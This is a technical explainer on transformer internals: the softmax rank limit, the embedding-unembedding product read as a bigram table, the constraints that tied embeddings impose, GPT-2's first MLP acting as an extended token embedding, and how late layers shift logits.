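Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, measured how much error the rank limit forces on a sample of text. The sample contained 83,963 prefixes, or stretches of 1 to 64 tokens, chosen to include both rare and common ones. For each prefix, Izzo counted how often each token came next in the Pile, the text on which EleutherAI trained the Pythia models. A model that could represent any function would minimize its training loss by reproducing these frequencies.

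Izzo then fitted a low-rank table directly to the sample. Each prefix had its own trainable vector of 2,560 numbers, the width of Pythia 2.8B, and a trainable matrix replaced W_U. Training minimized the cross-entropy between the softmax of the product of the vectors and the matrix and the observed frequencies. This setup removes the model's layers and keeps only the rank limit. Izzo measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities and ranges from 0 to 1.

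The fitted table came much closer to the observed frequencies than Pythia 2.8B did, and also closer than Pythia 12B, which is twice as wide. On this sample, the rank limit therefore explains little of the models' error. Izzo concludes that Yang and colleagues' high-rank hypothesis does not hold for these distributions, at least when a close approximation is enough.

The sample of 84,000 prefixes is small compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions Pythia made in training. A rank of 2,560 may be enough for the sample but not for billions of prefixes. Izzo replies that the sampled prefixes together occur about 254 billion times in the Pile, but leaves open whether the low rank persists in a larger sample.

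The sample is also easy to fit, for a reason that the circle argument explains. Half of the prefixes have an entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) of 0.24 or less, about that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06. If a prefix has only one observed continuation, two dimensions are enough to predict it as confidently as we like, and adding more such prefixes does not raise the rank required. The fit also had about 344 million adjustable numbers and did not have to work on any other text. The models had to compute their vectors from the prefix, and there was good reason not to copy every frequency. Among the tenth of prefixes that they matched worst, the median prefix occurred just twice in the Pile, so its observed frequencies are a poor guide to what could come next.

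Common prefixes with many possible continuations are a better test of whether the rank limit harms predictions, and the models predicted these continuations badly. For example, almost any variable name can follow a line of Java code that ends in "private String". This prefix occurs 14,151 times in the Pile, yet Pythia 12B's prediction was at a distance of 0.79 from the observed frequencies. Among prefixes with at least 10,000 occurrences, the rank correlation between entropy and error in this model was 0.81.

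The unembedding matrix may not be the cause even here. Among common prefixes with high entropy, Pythia 12B tended to have lower error on longer ones (a rank correlation of −0.70 between length and error), even though W_U is the same for all of them. Izzo suggests that a longer input may let the layers produce a wider range of distributions. Godey and Artzi report that most of the gradient is lost on its way back through W_U, so training could also fail to find predictions that the matrix can express.

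## The direct path from embedding to logits as a table of token pairs

If we remove every layer from a transformer, only the embedding and unembedding matrices remain. Elhage and colleagues began their analysis with this zero-layer transformer. Leaving out position vectors and normalization, its logits are

logits = W_U W_E t

where t is the vector that marks the current token with a 1. The product W_U W_E has a column for every current token and a row for every possible next token, so we can read it as a table of token pairs. The entry for "Obama" in the "Barack" column is the dot product of the embedding vector of "Barack" and the unembedding vector of "Obama".

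### A transformer with no layers can only learn bigrams

A zero-layer model has no access to earlier tokens, so the best it can do is match the bigram statistics of the training text, which are how often each token follows the current one. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, the entry for the pair A, B should be close to log P(B|A), the log-probability that B follows A. Any constant can be added to all the entries in a column, since the softmax cancels it.

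The model's width limits how closely the table can approximate bigram statistics. With GPT-2 small's dimensions and separate embedding and unembedding matrices, about 77 million parameters determine the table's 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues note a parallel with older word embeddings, many of which amount to factorizing a log-likelihood matrix, as Levy and Goldberg observed in 2014.

In such a table, a token's embedding vector determines what follows the token, and its unembedding vector determines what the token follows. For example, much the same words come before "a" and "an", so their unembedding vectors should be similar. But different words come after them, so their embedding vectors should differ. In *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, Bertolotti and Cazzola found that words with similar meanings tend to have similar input embeddings, while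 words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar output embeddings. Using one matrix for both works well to the extent that the words with similar meanings are also the ones that appear in similar contexts, which is the distributional hypothesis in linguistics.

If W_U were the inverse of W_E, the largest entry in each column of the table would be on the diagonal. The model would then predict that each token repeats immediately, which rarely happens in text.

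Elhage and colleagues tested how much the embedding and unembedding matrices use the same directions of the residual stream. They normalized both matrices, joined them, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The matrices shared some of these directions but not others. The direct path can use only the shared ones, because any part of an embedding vector that lies in a direction W_U doesn't use adds nothing to the logits. Directions that only the embedding uses can still carry information about the current token to the layers in between.

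### What is left for the direct path in a larger model

The same table appears in every larger transformer. In a model with one attention layer and no MLP, the logits at position i are

W_U W_E t_i + sum over heads and positions j of A_ij W_U W_OV W_E t_j

The first term is the zero-layer model. More layers add more terms but leave this one in place, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Since the first term depends only on the current token, it makes the same contribution in every context that ends in that token, apart from the scale factor in the final normalization.

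The contents of the table do change, because other terms can also predict which token usually follows the current one. Training adjusts all the terms together, so the direct path learns to correct what the others get wrong. According to Elhage and colleagues, it often seems to hold pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". A layer can learn once that nouns tend to follow adjectives and apply this to thousands of words, but no rule of English grammar predicts "Obama" after "Barack". A small entry in W_U W_E is poor evidence that a model has not learned a pair, since another path may supply it.

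Early in training, the direct path is closer to a plain bigram table. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived this for a model with attention layers but no MLPs. Their model does not compress tokens into d dimensions, so its direct path is a full V by V table with no rank limit. At the start, the model gives every token about the same probability. The first updates therefore raise pairs that occur more often than even guessing would predict and lower the rest. After s steps at a small learning rate η, the entry for A followed by B is approximately sη times

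P(A) P(B|A) − P(A)/V

The factor P(A) keeps every entry small when A is a rare token, however predictable the next token is, so the entries are not yet log P(B|A). A pair like "of the" should therefore appear in the table long before "Barack Obama".

Im and colleagues checked the formula in a three-layer model they trained on simple children's stories with a 3,000-word vocabulary. Over 100 passes through the data, the cosine similarity between the formula and the learned table never fell below 0.998. With a learning rate ten times higher, the similarity was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 (the loss from uniform guessing) to 5.35. That loss is still high, so both tests cover only early learning. In Pythia-1.4B, they compared correlations between token representations at each layer, which does not test W_U W_E itself.

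*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that during training, the predictions of LSTMs and transformers first approached the overall frequencies of single tokens, then the bigram distribution, and then moved away from it as the models learned to use more context. This is consistent with an early role for the direct path, although a model's output alone cannot show which component produced the bigram predictions.

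### Bigram patterns that a tied table cannot express

With tied embeddings, the table becomes W_Eᵀ W_E. Its entry for tokens A and B is e_A · e_B, the dot product of their embedding vectors. The table is symmetric because e_A · e_B equals e_B · e_A. It is also positive semidefinite, because for any vector x, xᵀ W_Eᵀ W_E x is the squared length of W_E x and so is never negative. Ignoring layer normalization, these two properties rule out some simple bigram patterns at any width.

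Let Z_A be the sum of the exponentials of all the logits after token A, so that P(B|A) = exp(e_A · e_B) / Z_A. Now compare the probability that A and B each repeat with the probability that each follows the other:

P(A|A) P(B|B) / (P(B|A) P(A|B)) = exp(|e_A|² + |e_B|² − 2 e_A · e_B) = exp(|e_A − e_B|²)

Both products contain Z_A and Z_B, which cancel. The exponent is a squared distance and cannot be negative, so

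P(A|A) P(B|B) ≥ P(B|A) P(A|B)

Suppose A and B alternate, each following the other with probability 0.9. Each can repeat with probability at most 0.1, so the product of the two repeat probabilities is at most 0.01, while the product of the two switching probabilities is 0.81. A tied table can't produce this pattern because it requires the first product to be at least as large as the second. If A and B are the only tokens, the best tied solution gives them the same vector and predicts each with probability 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 instead of the achievable 0.33. An untied model can produce the pattern with one dimension. With embedding values of 1 for A and −1 for B, and unembedding values of −1.1 for A and 1.1 for B, the logits after A are −1.1 for A and 1.1 for B, which gives B a probability of 0.9.

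A cycle causes a different problem. Let A usually lead to B, B to C, and C back to A. The expected next token has probability 0.8, and the other two tokens have probability 0.1 each. In a tied table, the probability of going once round the cycle is

P(B|A) P(C|B) P(A|C) = exp(e_A · e_B + e_B · e_C + e_C · e_A) / (Z_A Z_B Z_C)

The reverse direction uses the same three dot products and the same three sums, so it must have the same probability. But the forward product should be 0.8³ = 0.512 and the backward product 0.1³ = 0.001. Changing how often tokens repeat would not help, because neither product includes a repeat.

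The best tied table for this cycle gives all three tokens a probability of one third, whatever the current token is. The three tokens play equivalent roles, so the best solution treats them alike, and the table's symmetry then makes the next and the previous token equally likely. The inequality above prevents either from being more likely than a repeat, and under these constraints equal probabilities give the lowest loss. That loss is 1.10, against 0.64 for the true probabilities. An untied model can fit the cycle exactly in two dimensions. It places the three embedding vectors, each of length 1, at equal angles around a circle, and makes each token's unembedding vector 1.39 times the embedding vector of the token before it in the cycle.

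Giving each token an output bias, a fixed number added to its logit in every context, does not remove either restriction. In the first comparison, both products are multiplied by exp(b_A + b_B), where b_A and b_B are the biases. In the cycle, the products for both directions are multiplied by exp(b_A + b_B + b_C). A bias can make a token more likely in every context, but not only after a particular token.

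More generally, text generated by a tied zero-layer model has no preferred direction. In a very long sample, every pair of tokens would occur about equally often in both orders, including "Barack Obama" and "Obama Barack". In probability theory, such a model is called a reversible Markov chain. The model could still give "Obama" after "Barack" a higher probability than "Barack" after "Obama", but only because the two words differ in frequency.

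Normalization loosens these restrictions only partly. If the learned weights γ are all equal and we measure the vectors after subtracting their means, the exponent in the first comparison is proportional to (|e_A| + |e_B|)(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two vectors. This is never negative, so the inequality still holds. The two directions around a cycle can now have different probabilities, because normalization scales each current token's logits differently. Unequal weights in γ can break both rules.

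With tied embeddings, the direct path favours repeating the current token. After token A, the logit of A itself is |e_A|², while the logit of another token B is |e_A| |e_B| cos θ, where θ is the angle between their embedding vectors. If all embedding vectors had the same length, the current token would always rank first. The rest of the network must counteract this preference whenever a repeat is unlikely. Some attention heads may help, since Elhage and colleagues saw heads that attend mainly to the current token and seem to write the negative of what they read. The rest of the network can also supply the asymmetry that the tied direct path lacks, for instance by predicting bigrams through the first MLP.

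Because of this, the restrictions don't necessarily raise a full model's loss, and tying did not raise it in the comparison by Luo and colleagues.

### Repetition in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo

In GPT-2, if we multiply a token's embedding vector by the unembedding matrix, with no layers in between, the highest logit almost always belongs to the same token. W_U therefore comes close to undoing W_E, at least for the top prediction.

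In the few exceptions, another token B has a higher logit than A after token A. This requires |e_B| cos θ to exceed |e_A|, so B's vector must be longer than A's and point in nearly the same direction. In GPT-2, the top prediction for some tokens that begin with a space is the same word without the space. The two versions have similar vectors, and the vector for the version with the space tends to be shorter. Other exceptions involve stray bytes and fragments of web pages such as "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", which has one of the 20 longest embedding vectors in the vocabulary and is the top prediction for many other odd tokens.

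GPT-Neo, an earlier family of models from EleutherAI with tied embeddings, at first seems to contradict this. Its table returns the same token whatever the input, namely the one with the longest vector. The cause is a large constant vector c that all its embedding vectors share. If we write each embedding vector as e_A = c + r_A, the logit of B after A is

e_A · e_B = |c|² + c · r_A + c · r_B + r_A · r_B

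The first two terms are the same for every B, so the softmax cancels them. The third term depends on B but not on A, so it acts as an output bias. When c is long, this term outweighs the last one and the same token ranks first for every A. Subtracting the mean embedding vector removes the third term, and the remaining vectors look normal.

The push towards repetition is present in GPT-Neo even without removing the mean, because an output bias cancels when we compare repeats with swaps. The push may not show up in a list of top predictions, since the inequality can hold even when a token's own logit isn't the highest. To look for it in another model, we should therefore either remove the mean first or compare the products of probabilities.

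The push may also explain why the logit lens so often returned the input token when Belrose and colleagues applied it to OPT-125M, which has tied embeddings. A tied unembedding will tend to return the input token as long as that token's original embedding makes up a large part of the residual stream.

### Reading the table in untied models

In an untied model, the direct path's logit for repeating the current token is the dot product of that token's embedding and unembedding vectors, which are learned separately. These two vectors are largely orthogonal in the models that *Representational Capacity* compared, so the direct path in those models has little built-in tendency to repeat the current token. But this measurement covers only the diagonal of the table. Whether the direct path predicts bigrams depends on the other entries, which are dot products of one token's embedding vector with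 another token's unembedding vector.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) also shows that the largest of these entries may not be useful. Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic trained a one-layer transformer with a width of 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096. It has no normalization, so W_U W_E gives the current token's exact contribution to the logits along the direct path. The embedding and unembedding matrices are separate and hold 2.1 million of the model's 2.9 million parameters.

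In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the token "E" follows "IN", but the largest entry in the "IN" column belongs to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The table's 16.8 million entries are computed from only 2.1 million parameters, so training cannot raise the useful entries without also changing others.

An entry like this can remain large because it does little damage. Suppose that the table adds a positive number w to the logit of token v, the model gives v a probability of p, and some other token comes next. Removing the entry would change the loss by

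log(1 − p(1 − exp(−w)))

This is always negative, so removing the entry would improve the model. But the change is close to zero if p is close to zero. The attention head and MLP outputs usually make "utions" very unlikely after "IN", so training does little to correct the table.

Turner and colleagues therefore ranked entries by their estimated effect on the model's predictions. This estimate is proportional to w² times the average of p(1 − p) over the contexts where the current token occurs. By this measure, the "utions" entry had about a thousandth of the effect of the strongest entries in its column. The top two were now "T" and "E", and the other leading entries were plausible continuations in capital letters. The ranking is a better guide than size alone, though it does not remove every harmful entry.

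The same example shows that the direct path's top prediction can reveal little about the model's final one. With the position vector included, the direct path gave its highest score to "Mrs", the attention layer to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". None of the three paths ranked the correct token, "E", first, but it was the only continuation to which all three gave fairly high scores. Interpreting an entry such as "Barack" to "Obama" convincingly therefore requires evidence from text as well as from the weights. The pair must occur in the text, and removing the entry must make the prediction worse.

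### Adding a second table

Luo and colleagues kept the two ends of the model tied but used two shared tables. In their design, onóna, the model reads the average of a token's vectors from two embedding matrices, E₁ and E₂. At the output, each matrix produces its own softmax distribution, and the model mixes the two with a weight that depends only on the current token. The direct path then consists of two tables:

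½ E₁ᵀ (E₁ + E₂) and ½ E₂ᵀ (E₁ + E₂)

Neither has to be symmetric, although their sum is. In the set of runs where untying raised the loss slightly, onóna lowered it by 0.020. But onóna also adds about 39 million parameters and escapes the rank limit of a single softmax, so the lower loss is not evidence that symmetry was limiting the tied model.

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers have an explicit bigram table. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron has few connections and researchers can trace them by hand. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is not zero. The embedding and unembedding matrices are untied and are sparse as well, which leaves W_U W_E little room to store pairs. They therefore added a dense V by V matrix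 B, whose entries for the current token go straight into the logits:

logits = W_U y + B t

Gao and colleagues give several reasons for including the table. Without it, the model would have to use its few nonzero weights to memorize which token tends to follow which, and this would take up space in the MLPs and attention heads. The table also lowers the loss. Although it is dense, it is easy to interpret because each entry concerns just one pair of tokens.

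Such a table can have any rank up to V, so the width of the model no longer limits which bigrams it can store. It relieves the softmax bottleneck less, because all contexts that end in the same token receive the same column of B. Differences between their predictions must still come from W_U y, which can vary in at most d dimensions. The number of entries in B also grows with the square of the vocabulary. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, B would have 2.5 billion entries, about 20 times as many as all the parameters of GPT-2 small.

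## The first MLP layer of GPT-2 as an extended token embedding

Studies of individual tasks suggest that later heads in GPT-2 small identify the tokens at earlier positions mostly by reading the output of MLP0, the first MLP layer, rather than the original embedding vectors from W_E. Layers can only add to the residual stream, so the original vectors remain there, and even a head in layer 9 could read them. If later heads do rely mostly on MLP0, W_E mainly provides input to the first layer, which computes the vectors that the rest of the model uses.

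### Two circuits that depend on MLP0

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small predicts who receives something. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends at "John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit averaged 3.56 higher than the repeated name's. Three late attention heads do most of the final step by attending to the earlier "Mary" and copying it to the output.

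Wang and colleagues then ablated each MLP in turn, replacing its output with an average over similar sentences with random names. Only ablating MLP0 had a large effect. The logit difference changed sign, so the model favoured the repeated name. Ablating the other eleven MLPs together had a similar effect, giving a logit difference of −1.1.

This ablation leaves the embedding of "Mary" in the stream and removes only what MLP0 adds about the particular name. If later heads could read the name equally well from W_E, performance should have dropped less. The result shows that the model depends on MLP0, but we would have to remove W_E as well to know whether it also depends on the original embedding.

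The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* for TransformerLens, a software library for studying transformers, uses a different intervention on the same task. It pairs sentences that differ only in the second mention of a name, so that one has "John gave the bag to" and the other "Mary gave the bag to". It runs the model on one sentence but replaces an MLP's output at one position with that MLP's output from the other sentence. Replacing MLP0's output at the second name greatly changed the prediction. The residual stream at that position then held the embedding of one name and MLP0's output for the other, so the later layers must have relied heavily on MLP0's output.

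However, MLP0's output may contain more than the name, because its input includes the output of the first attention layer, where Wang and colleagues found two heads that help to detect repeated names. The demonstration describes the idea that MLP0 extends the embedding as a "best guess", with only suggestive evidence, and gives tied embeddings as a possible cause.

The second circuit handles years. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small puts most of its probability on two-digit endings above 32. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found that heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to "32" and copy it to the last position, where the last four MLPs raise the logits of later years. To find out what these heads copy, Hanna et al. replaced the outputs of earlier components, one path at a time, with their outputs on the same sentence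 with "01" in place of "32".

The information about "32" came mostly from MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0. MLP0 did not depend on any of the heads before it, so it must have worked mainly from the token's embedding. When Hanna and colleagues extended their circuit back to these early components, it kept 98.3% of its performance, measured as the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. The experiments compare heads and MLPs but leave out the embedding's own contribution to the later heads. MLP0 also has a smaller role here than in the name task, since MLPs 1 to 3 also supply the information.

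*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) cites both studies for the claim that MLP0's output is often more important than the embedding when a circuit needs a token's identity. This claim goes a little beyond the evidence, because neither study directly compared the two.

McDougall and colleagues supply a more direct comparison themselves, for L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10), which lowers the logits of tokens that the model is about to repeat. In the name task, this head attends more to "Mary" than to "John". Let q be the vector at the last position and let k_Mary and k_John be the vectors at the two names, all after normalization. The difference between the head's two attention scores, before scaling, is then

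qᵀ W_QK (k_Mary − k_John)

Each k is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so this difference splits into one contribution per component. MLP0 made the largest contribution on the side of the names.

### Defining the effective embedding

McDougall and colleagues call the vector that MLP0 produces from a token alone its effective embedding. To compute it for a token A, we take the embedding vector e_A from W_E, skip the first attention layer so that no other token can contribute, normalize the vector and pass it through MLP0. We keep only the output of MLP0:

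effective embedding of A = MLP0(LN(e_A))

Doing this for the whole vocabulary gives a new d by V matrix, W_EE, which has one column per token, like W_E. The result does not include the original vector e_A, although e_A remains in the residual stream when the model runs normally. The calculation also leaves out the position vector, so a token has the same effective embedding at every position.

MLP0 applies a nonlinear function to 3,072 neurons, so W_EE is not just W_E multiplied by a fixed matrix. A matrix would preserve every linear relation between embedding vectors, including those behind word analogies, but MLP0 can break them. It can also move tokens with similar embeddings far apart, or bring tokens with dissimilar embeddings close together.

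### Replacing W_E in the OV and QK products

For a head in the first layer, W_U W_OV W_E shows how attending to each token changes the logits. Using the same product for a head in layer 10 assumes that the head still reads the original embeddings. If it reads MLP0's output, the better table is

W_U W_OV W_EE

Each column approximates what the head adds to the logits when it attends to only one token, apart from the normalization scale factor. Large positive entries on the diagonal mean that the head copies tokens, and large negative ones mean that it suppresses them. For most tokens, the diagonal entry in L10H7's table is among the most negative in its column. On real text, the head suppressed the tokens it attended to nearly as consistently as the table predicts.

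Wang and colleagues had used a related method to test their three copying heads. They took the whole residual stream at a name's position just after MLP0, multiplied it by a head's W_OV, and applied the final normalization and W_U. The name was among the top five resulting logits more than 95% of the time for each of the three heads, but less than 20% of the time for an average head. This confirms that the heads copy names, but it cannot show whether they read MLP0's output or the token embedding from W_E, because the stream after MLP0 contains both.

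In a QK product, the right choice for the attending position depends on what the head looks for. Some heads look for earlier copies of the current token. For these, both positions need effective embeddings:

W_EEᵀ W_QK W_EE

L10H7 instead looks for a token that the model is about to predict. Earlier layers write such a prediction roughly along the token's unembedding vector, so McDougall and colleagues used

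W_U W_QK W_EE

The rows now stand for tokens that the model may predict next, and the columns for tokens that already occur in the text. If we used W_E in both products, the products would be identical in GPT-2, because W_U is the transpose of W_E when we ignore the learned weights of normalization. We then couldn't tell a head that matches the current token from one that matches a predicted token. With the effective embedding, the products differ. L3H0, a head that Wang and colleagues found to detect repeated tokens, matched tokens to themselves much better with effective embeddings at the attending position than with unembedding vectors, while the reverse was true for L10H7.

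The effective embedding also helps to show how one head affects the attention of a later one. Let W_OV belong to an early head that copies token A to the current position, and W_QK to a later head at that position. The table

W_EEᵀ W_OVᵀ W_QK W_EE

has a row for each token A and a column for each token B to which the later head might attend. A high entry means that copying A makes the later head attend more to B. McDougall and colleagues used this table to study how the name-copying heads change the attention of heads after them.

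### Deleting W_E after the first layer

Ryan Greenblatt found a simple way to test whether later layers need the original embedding. After layer 0, the stream at a position is

x = e_A + p + a + m

where p is the position vector, a the output of the first attention layer and m the output of MLP0. The test lets layer 0 run normally, then subtracts e_A and runs the remaining eleven layers on p + a + m.

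McDougall and colleagues measured the effect on the first 1,024 tokens of each of 3,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. Deleting the token embeddings after the first layer had used them did not make the model worse. The average loss was 3.047 for the intact model and 3.044 after the deletion, which correspond to perplexities of about 21.05 and 20.99.

Training could not have made this improvement just by changing W_E. Layer 0 needs W_E as its input, the output needs the same matrix as W_U, and the stream carries each embedding forward. To remove it, some layer would have to use part of its capacity to write the negative of each embedding. The 0.003 fall in loss is also too small to show that the original embeddings do harm. The test is informative because removing them from the stream did not noticeably raise the loss.

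However, subtracting e_A removes both a source of information for later layers and the direct path's contribution to the logits, which in GPT-2 strongly favours repeating the current token. The rest of the network has learned to work with this contribution, so removing it could lower or raise the loss. A small overall change in loss could therefore hide two larger effects that cancel. We could separate them by deleting e_A only from the inputs of the later layers, or only from the final sum.

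Average loss can also conceal changes in individual predictions, which KL divergence from the intact model would reveal.

The test also does not show that MLP0's output alone identifies the token. The attention output a remains in the stream, and some heads in the first layer attend mostly to the current token, so they can add a transformed copy of its embedding. Hanna and colleagues found that three heads in this layer contributed directly to what later heads copied. Also, m is MLP0's output in the actual context, whereas the effective embedding is its output with attention removed. The test shows that later layers can work without e_A, but it does not measure how well a context-free vector can replace the whole stream.

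### How much of a real attention score it explains

McDougall and colleagues tested such a replacement for L10H7. They selected the 5% of predictions for which the head was most useful and, in each, the two tokens it attended to most, excluding the marker at the start of the text. At each of these tokens, they kept only the component of the head's input along the token's effective embedding, then recomputed the attention.

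The head's attention to these tokens had averaged 0.21. It fell by a median of 0.09, and by 0.19 or more for a quarter of the tokens. McDougall and colleagues conclude that the effective embedding does not faithfully capture the head's attention. It is still useful for identifying which tokens the head attends to, because a table computed from the weights can rank the right token first even if the scores in real text also depend on other information.

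A richer approximation worked somewhat better. It used the residual stream just before L10H7, taken from a run in which each position could attend only to itself and to the start of the text. This context-free residual state contains everything that the first ten layers can compute about a token without information from its neighbours. Projecting the head's input onto this state changed attention by a median of −0.06.

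The improvement suggests that the layers after MLP0 continue to process the token's identity. Hanna and colleagues' circuit also suggests this, since it uses MLPs 0 to 3. Treating MLP0 as the end of the embedding is therefore partly a convenience, chosen because it is the earliest point at which the original vector is no longer needed. Most of the remaining loss of attention presumably occurs because a context-free vector cannot contain information about other tokens.

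### Joining the pieces of a word

The first attention layer supplies some of this information. GPT-2's tokenizer splits many words into pieces, and a piece such as "iens" means little without the piece before it, which could be " sap" or "Al". Detokenization is the process of combining such pieces. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) showed from the weights alone that the first attention layer of GPT-2 small is suited to this task.

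Before the first layer, the stream at each position is just a token vector plus a position vector, e + p. Leaving normalization aside, the attention score between a current position i and an earlier position j is

(e_i + p_i)ᵀ W_QK (e_j + p_j) + bᵀ(e_j + p_j)

where b comes from a bias in the head. Multiplying this out gives six terms, and each one can be studied separately. The term e_iᵀ W_QK e_j depends only on the two tokens, so we can calculate it for every pair in the vocabulary without running the model on any text.

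When the current token is "iens", head 7 scores " sap" highest of all 50,257 tokens and "Al" second, which would complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", its top five include " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael", so the same mechanism applies to names of several words. Kamoda and colleagues tested how well each head's scores pick out the tokens that often come just before the current one in OpenWebText. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 had the highest average at 0.88, followed by head 11 at 0.81 and head 6 at 0.79. Head 1 averaged 0.40. Its scores are highest when both tokens are the same, and on real text it attends mostly to the current position.

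Two position terms together favour the most recent tokens, where the other pieces of a word will be. The term bᵀp_j rises almost linearly with position in most heads. The term p_iᵀ W_QK p_j rises and falls in waves but is also high for positions close to the current one. The term bᵀe_j gives some tokens a higher score whatever the current token is. In head 7 it tends to be higher for rare tokens, and its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68.

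Kamoda and colleagues analyze where the heads attend, but not what the heads write or how MLP0 processes it. They also don't explain how a head avoids joining tokens that are already complete words. Other studies they review indicate that joining continues beyond the first layer. For instance, Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single vector from a middle layer can be enough to recover all the tokens of a word.

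By definition, the effective embedding leaves out this joining step, so the token "iens" has the same effective embedding in "sapiens" and "Aliens". Less is lost for a piece like "keley", which rarely occurs outside "Berkeley" and so can identify the word by itself. The loss is also small for whole-word tokens. Both circuit studies used tokens that need little joining. Wang and colleagues chose single-token names, and the heads in the greater-than circuit copy single two-digit tokens. These tasks probably make MLP0 look more like a plain lookup table than it is on ordinary text, where the first attention layer contributes more.

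### Little evidence beyond GPT-2

Most of the evidence for an extended embedding comes from GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues also applied the table W_U W_QK W_EE to every head of the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most opposed the right answer in the name task. The effective embedding therefore seems to approximate what some later heads read in GPT-2 Medium too, but the two models share a design, training data and tied embeddings, so the result may not extend to other models.

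There is little direct evidence that MLP0 acts as an extended embedding in Llama, Gemma or Qwen. McDougall and colleagues found heads in Pythia models that suppress repeated tokens, though more weakly than in GPT-2. But they identified these heads by their behaviour, so the heads could be reading a token's identity from either MLP0 or W_E.

Pythia would be a good model on which to repeat the deletion test. In GPT-2, MLP0 reads the stream after the first attention layer has written to it. In Pythia, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer both read the same input, and position enters only inside the attention heads. The output of Pythia's MLP0 therefore depends only on the current token, and the effective embedding is its exact output. It also follows that MLP0 cannot help to join word pieces in Pythia, and the second layer's MLP is the first that could.

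Pythia's embeddings are untied, so the test would also help show whether tied embeddings cause models to rely on MLP0. If Pythia's later layers could also do without W_E, tying could not be the whole explanation. If deleting W_E raised the loss sharply, tying would become a more likely explanation, although GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in other ways.

### Models that store lookups in tables

Since the effective embedding depends on a single token, a program could calculate it once for every token in the vocabulary and store the results in a table. For GPT-2 small, the table would hold 38.6 million numbers, whereas MLP0 has about 4.7 million parameters. Using the table would therefore take less arithmetic than computing the vectors each time, but more memory. The table could only approximate MLP0, because MLP0's input also includes positional information and the output of the first attention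 layer.

Some recent models store additional vectors of this kind. Google's Gemma 3n, released in 2025, has per-layer embeddings, which are extra vectors stored for each token and used in individual layers. They can be stored outside the processor's fast memory and fetched as the layers run. Later layers thus receive information about the token directly, without having to recover it from the residual stream.

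SCONE, which Google researchers proposed in 2025, stores vectors for frequent sequences of several tokens. During training, a separate transformer learns to produce these vectors. After training, a program computes them once and saves them in a table. The main model then looks up the vector for the sequence that ends at the current token. If the table had an entry for " sap" followed by "iens", the model would receive a vector for the whole word before its first attention layer. The table can cover only common sequences, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows 2.5 billion pairs alone. SCONE leaves the output vocabulary unchanged, so the unembedding matrix does not grow with the number of stored sequences.

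## The directions in which a late layer can change the prediction

Late layers affect the prediction mainly through the unembedding matrix. In direct logit attribution, a layer that adds a vector δ to the final residual stream changes the logit of token v by w_v · δ, where w_v is the unembedding vector for v. The change therefore depends on both the direction and the length of δ.

### Raising one token over another

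The log-odds of token A over token B change by (w_A − w_B) · δ. For a given length, the change is largest when δ points along w_A − w_B, the logit-difference direction, and zero when δ is perpendicular to it. Take a model of width three with three tokens:

w_A = (1, 1, 0), w_B = (−1, 1, 0), w_C = (0, 1, 0)

Suppose each token starts with a probability of one third. The four writes below all have length 1.

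| Write | Logit changes of A, B, C | New probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), along w_A − w_B | 1, −1, 0 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0), along w_A | 1.41, 0, 0.71 | 0.58, 0.14, 0.28 |
| (0, 1, 0), along the mean of the three vectors | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| (0, 0, 1), which W_U ignores | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

Writing along A's vector raises A's logit the most, but it raises A's probability less than the first write does, because part of the write raises all three logits together.

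The write along the mean has no effect here only because all three tokens have the same dot product with the mean. If w_C were (0, 4, 0), the mean would still point in the same direction, but the same write would raise C's logit by 4 and the others by 1, giving C a probability of 0.91. Writing along the mean usually changes the probabilities, because real tokens have different dot products with it, even though subtracting the mean vector from every row of W_U changes none of them.

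To raise the probability of A against all other tokens at once, the most effective small write points along

w_A − sum over v of p(v) w_v

The direction that increases a token's log probability fastest is its unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector, weighted by the current probabilities, so it depends on what the model already predicts. For a small write, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. A small write that changes only the logits of very unlikely tokens therefore has little effect on the overall prediction.

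### Spelling variants, length and frequency

Tokens with similar unembedding vectors are hard to separate. If two unembedding vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, their difference has length 1.41. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, the difference has length 0.45, and a layer must add a vector about three times as long to change the log-odds between the two tokens by the same amount.

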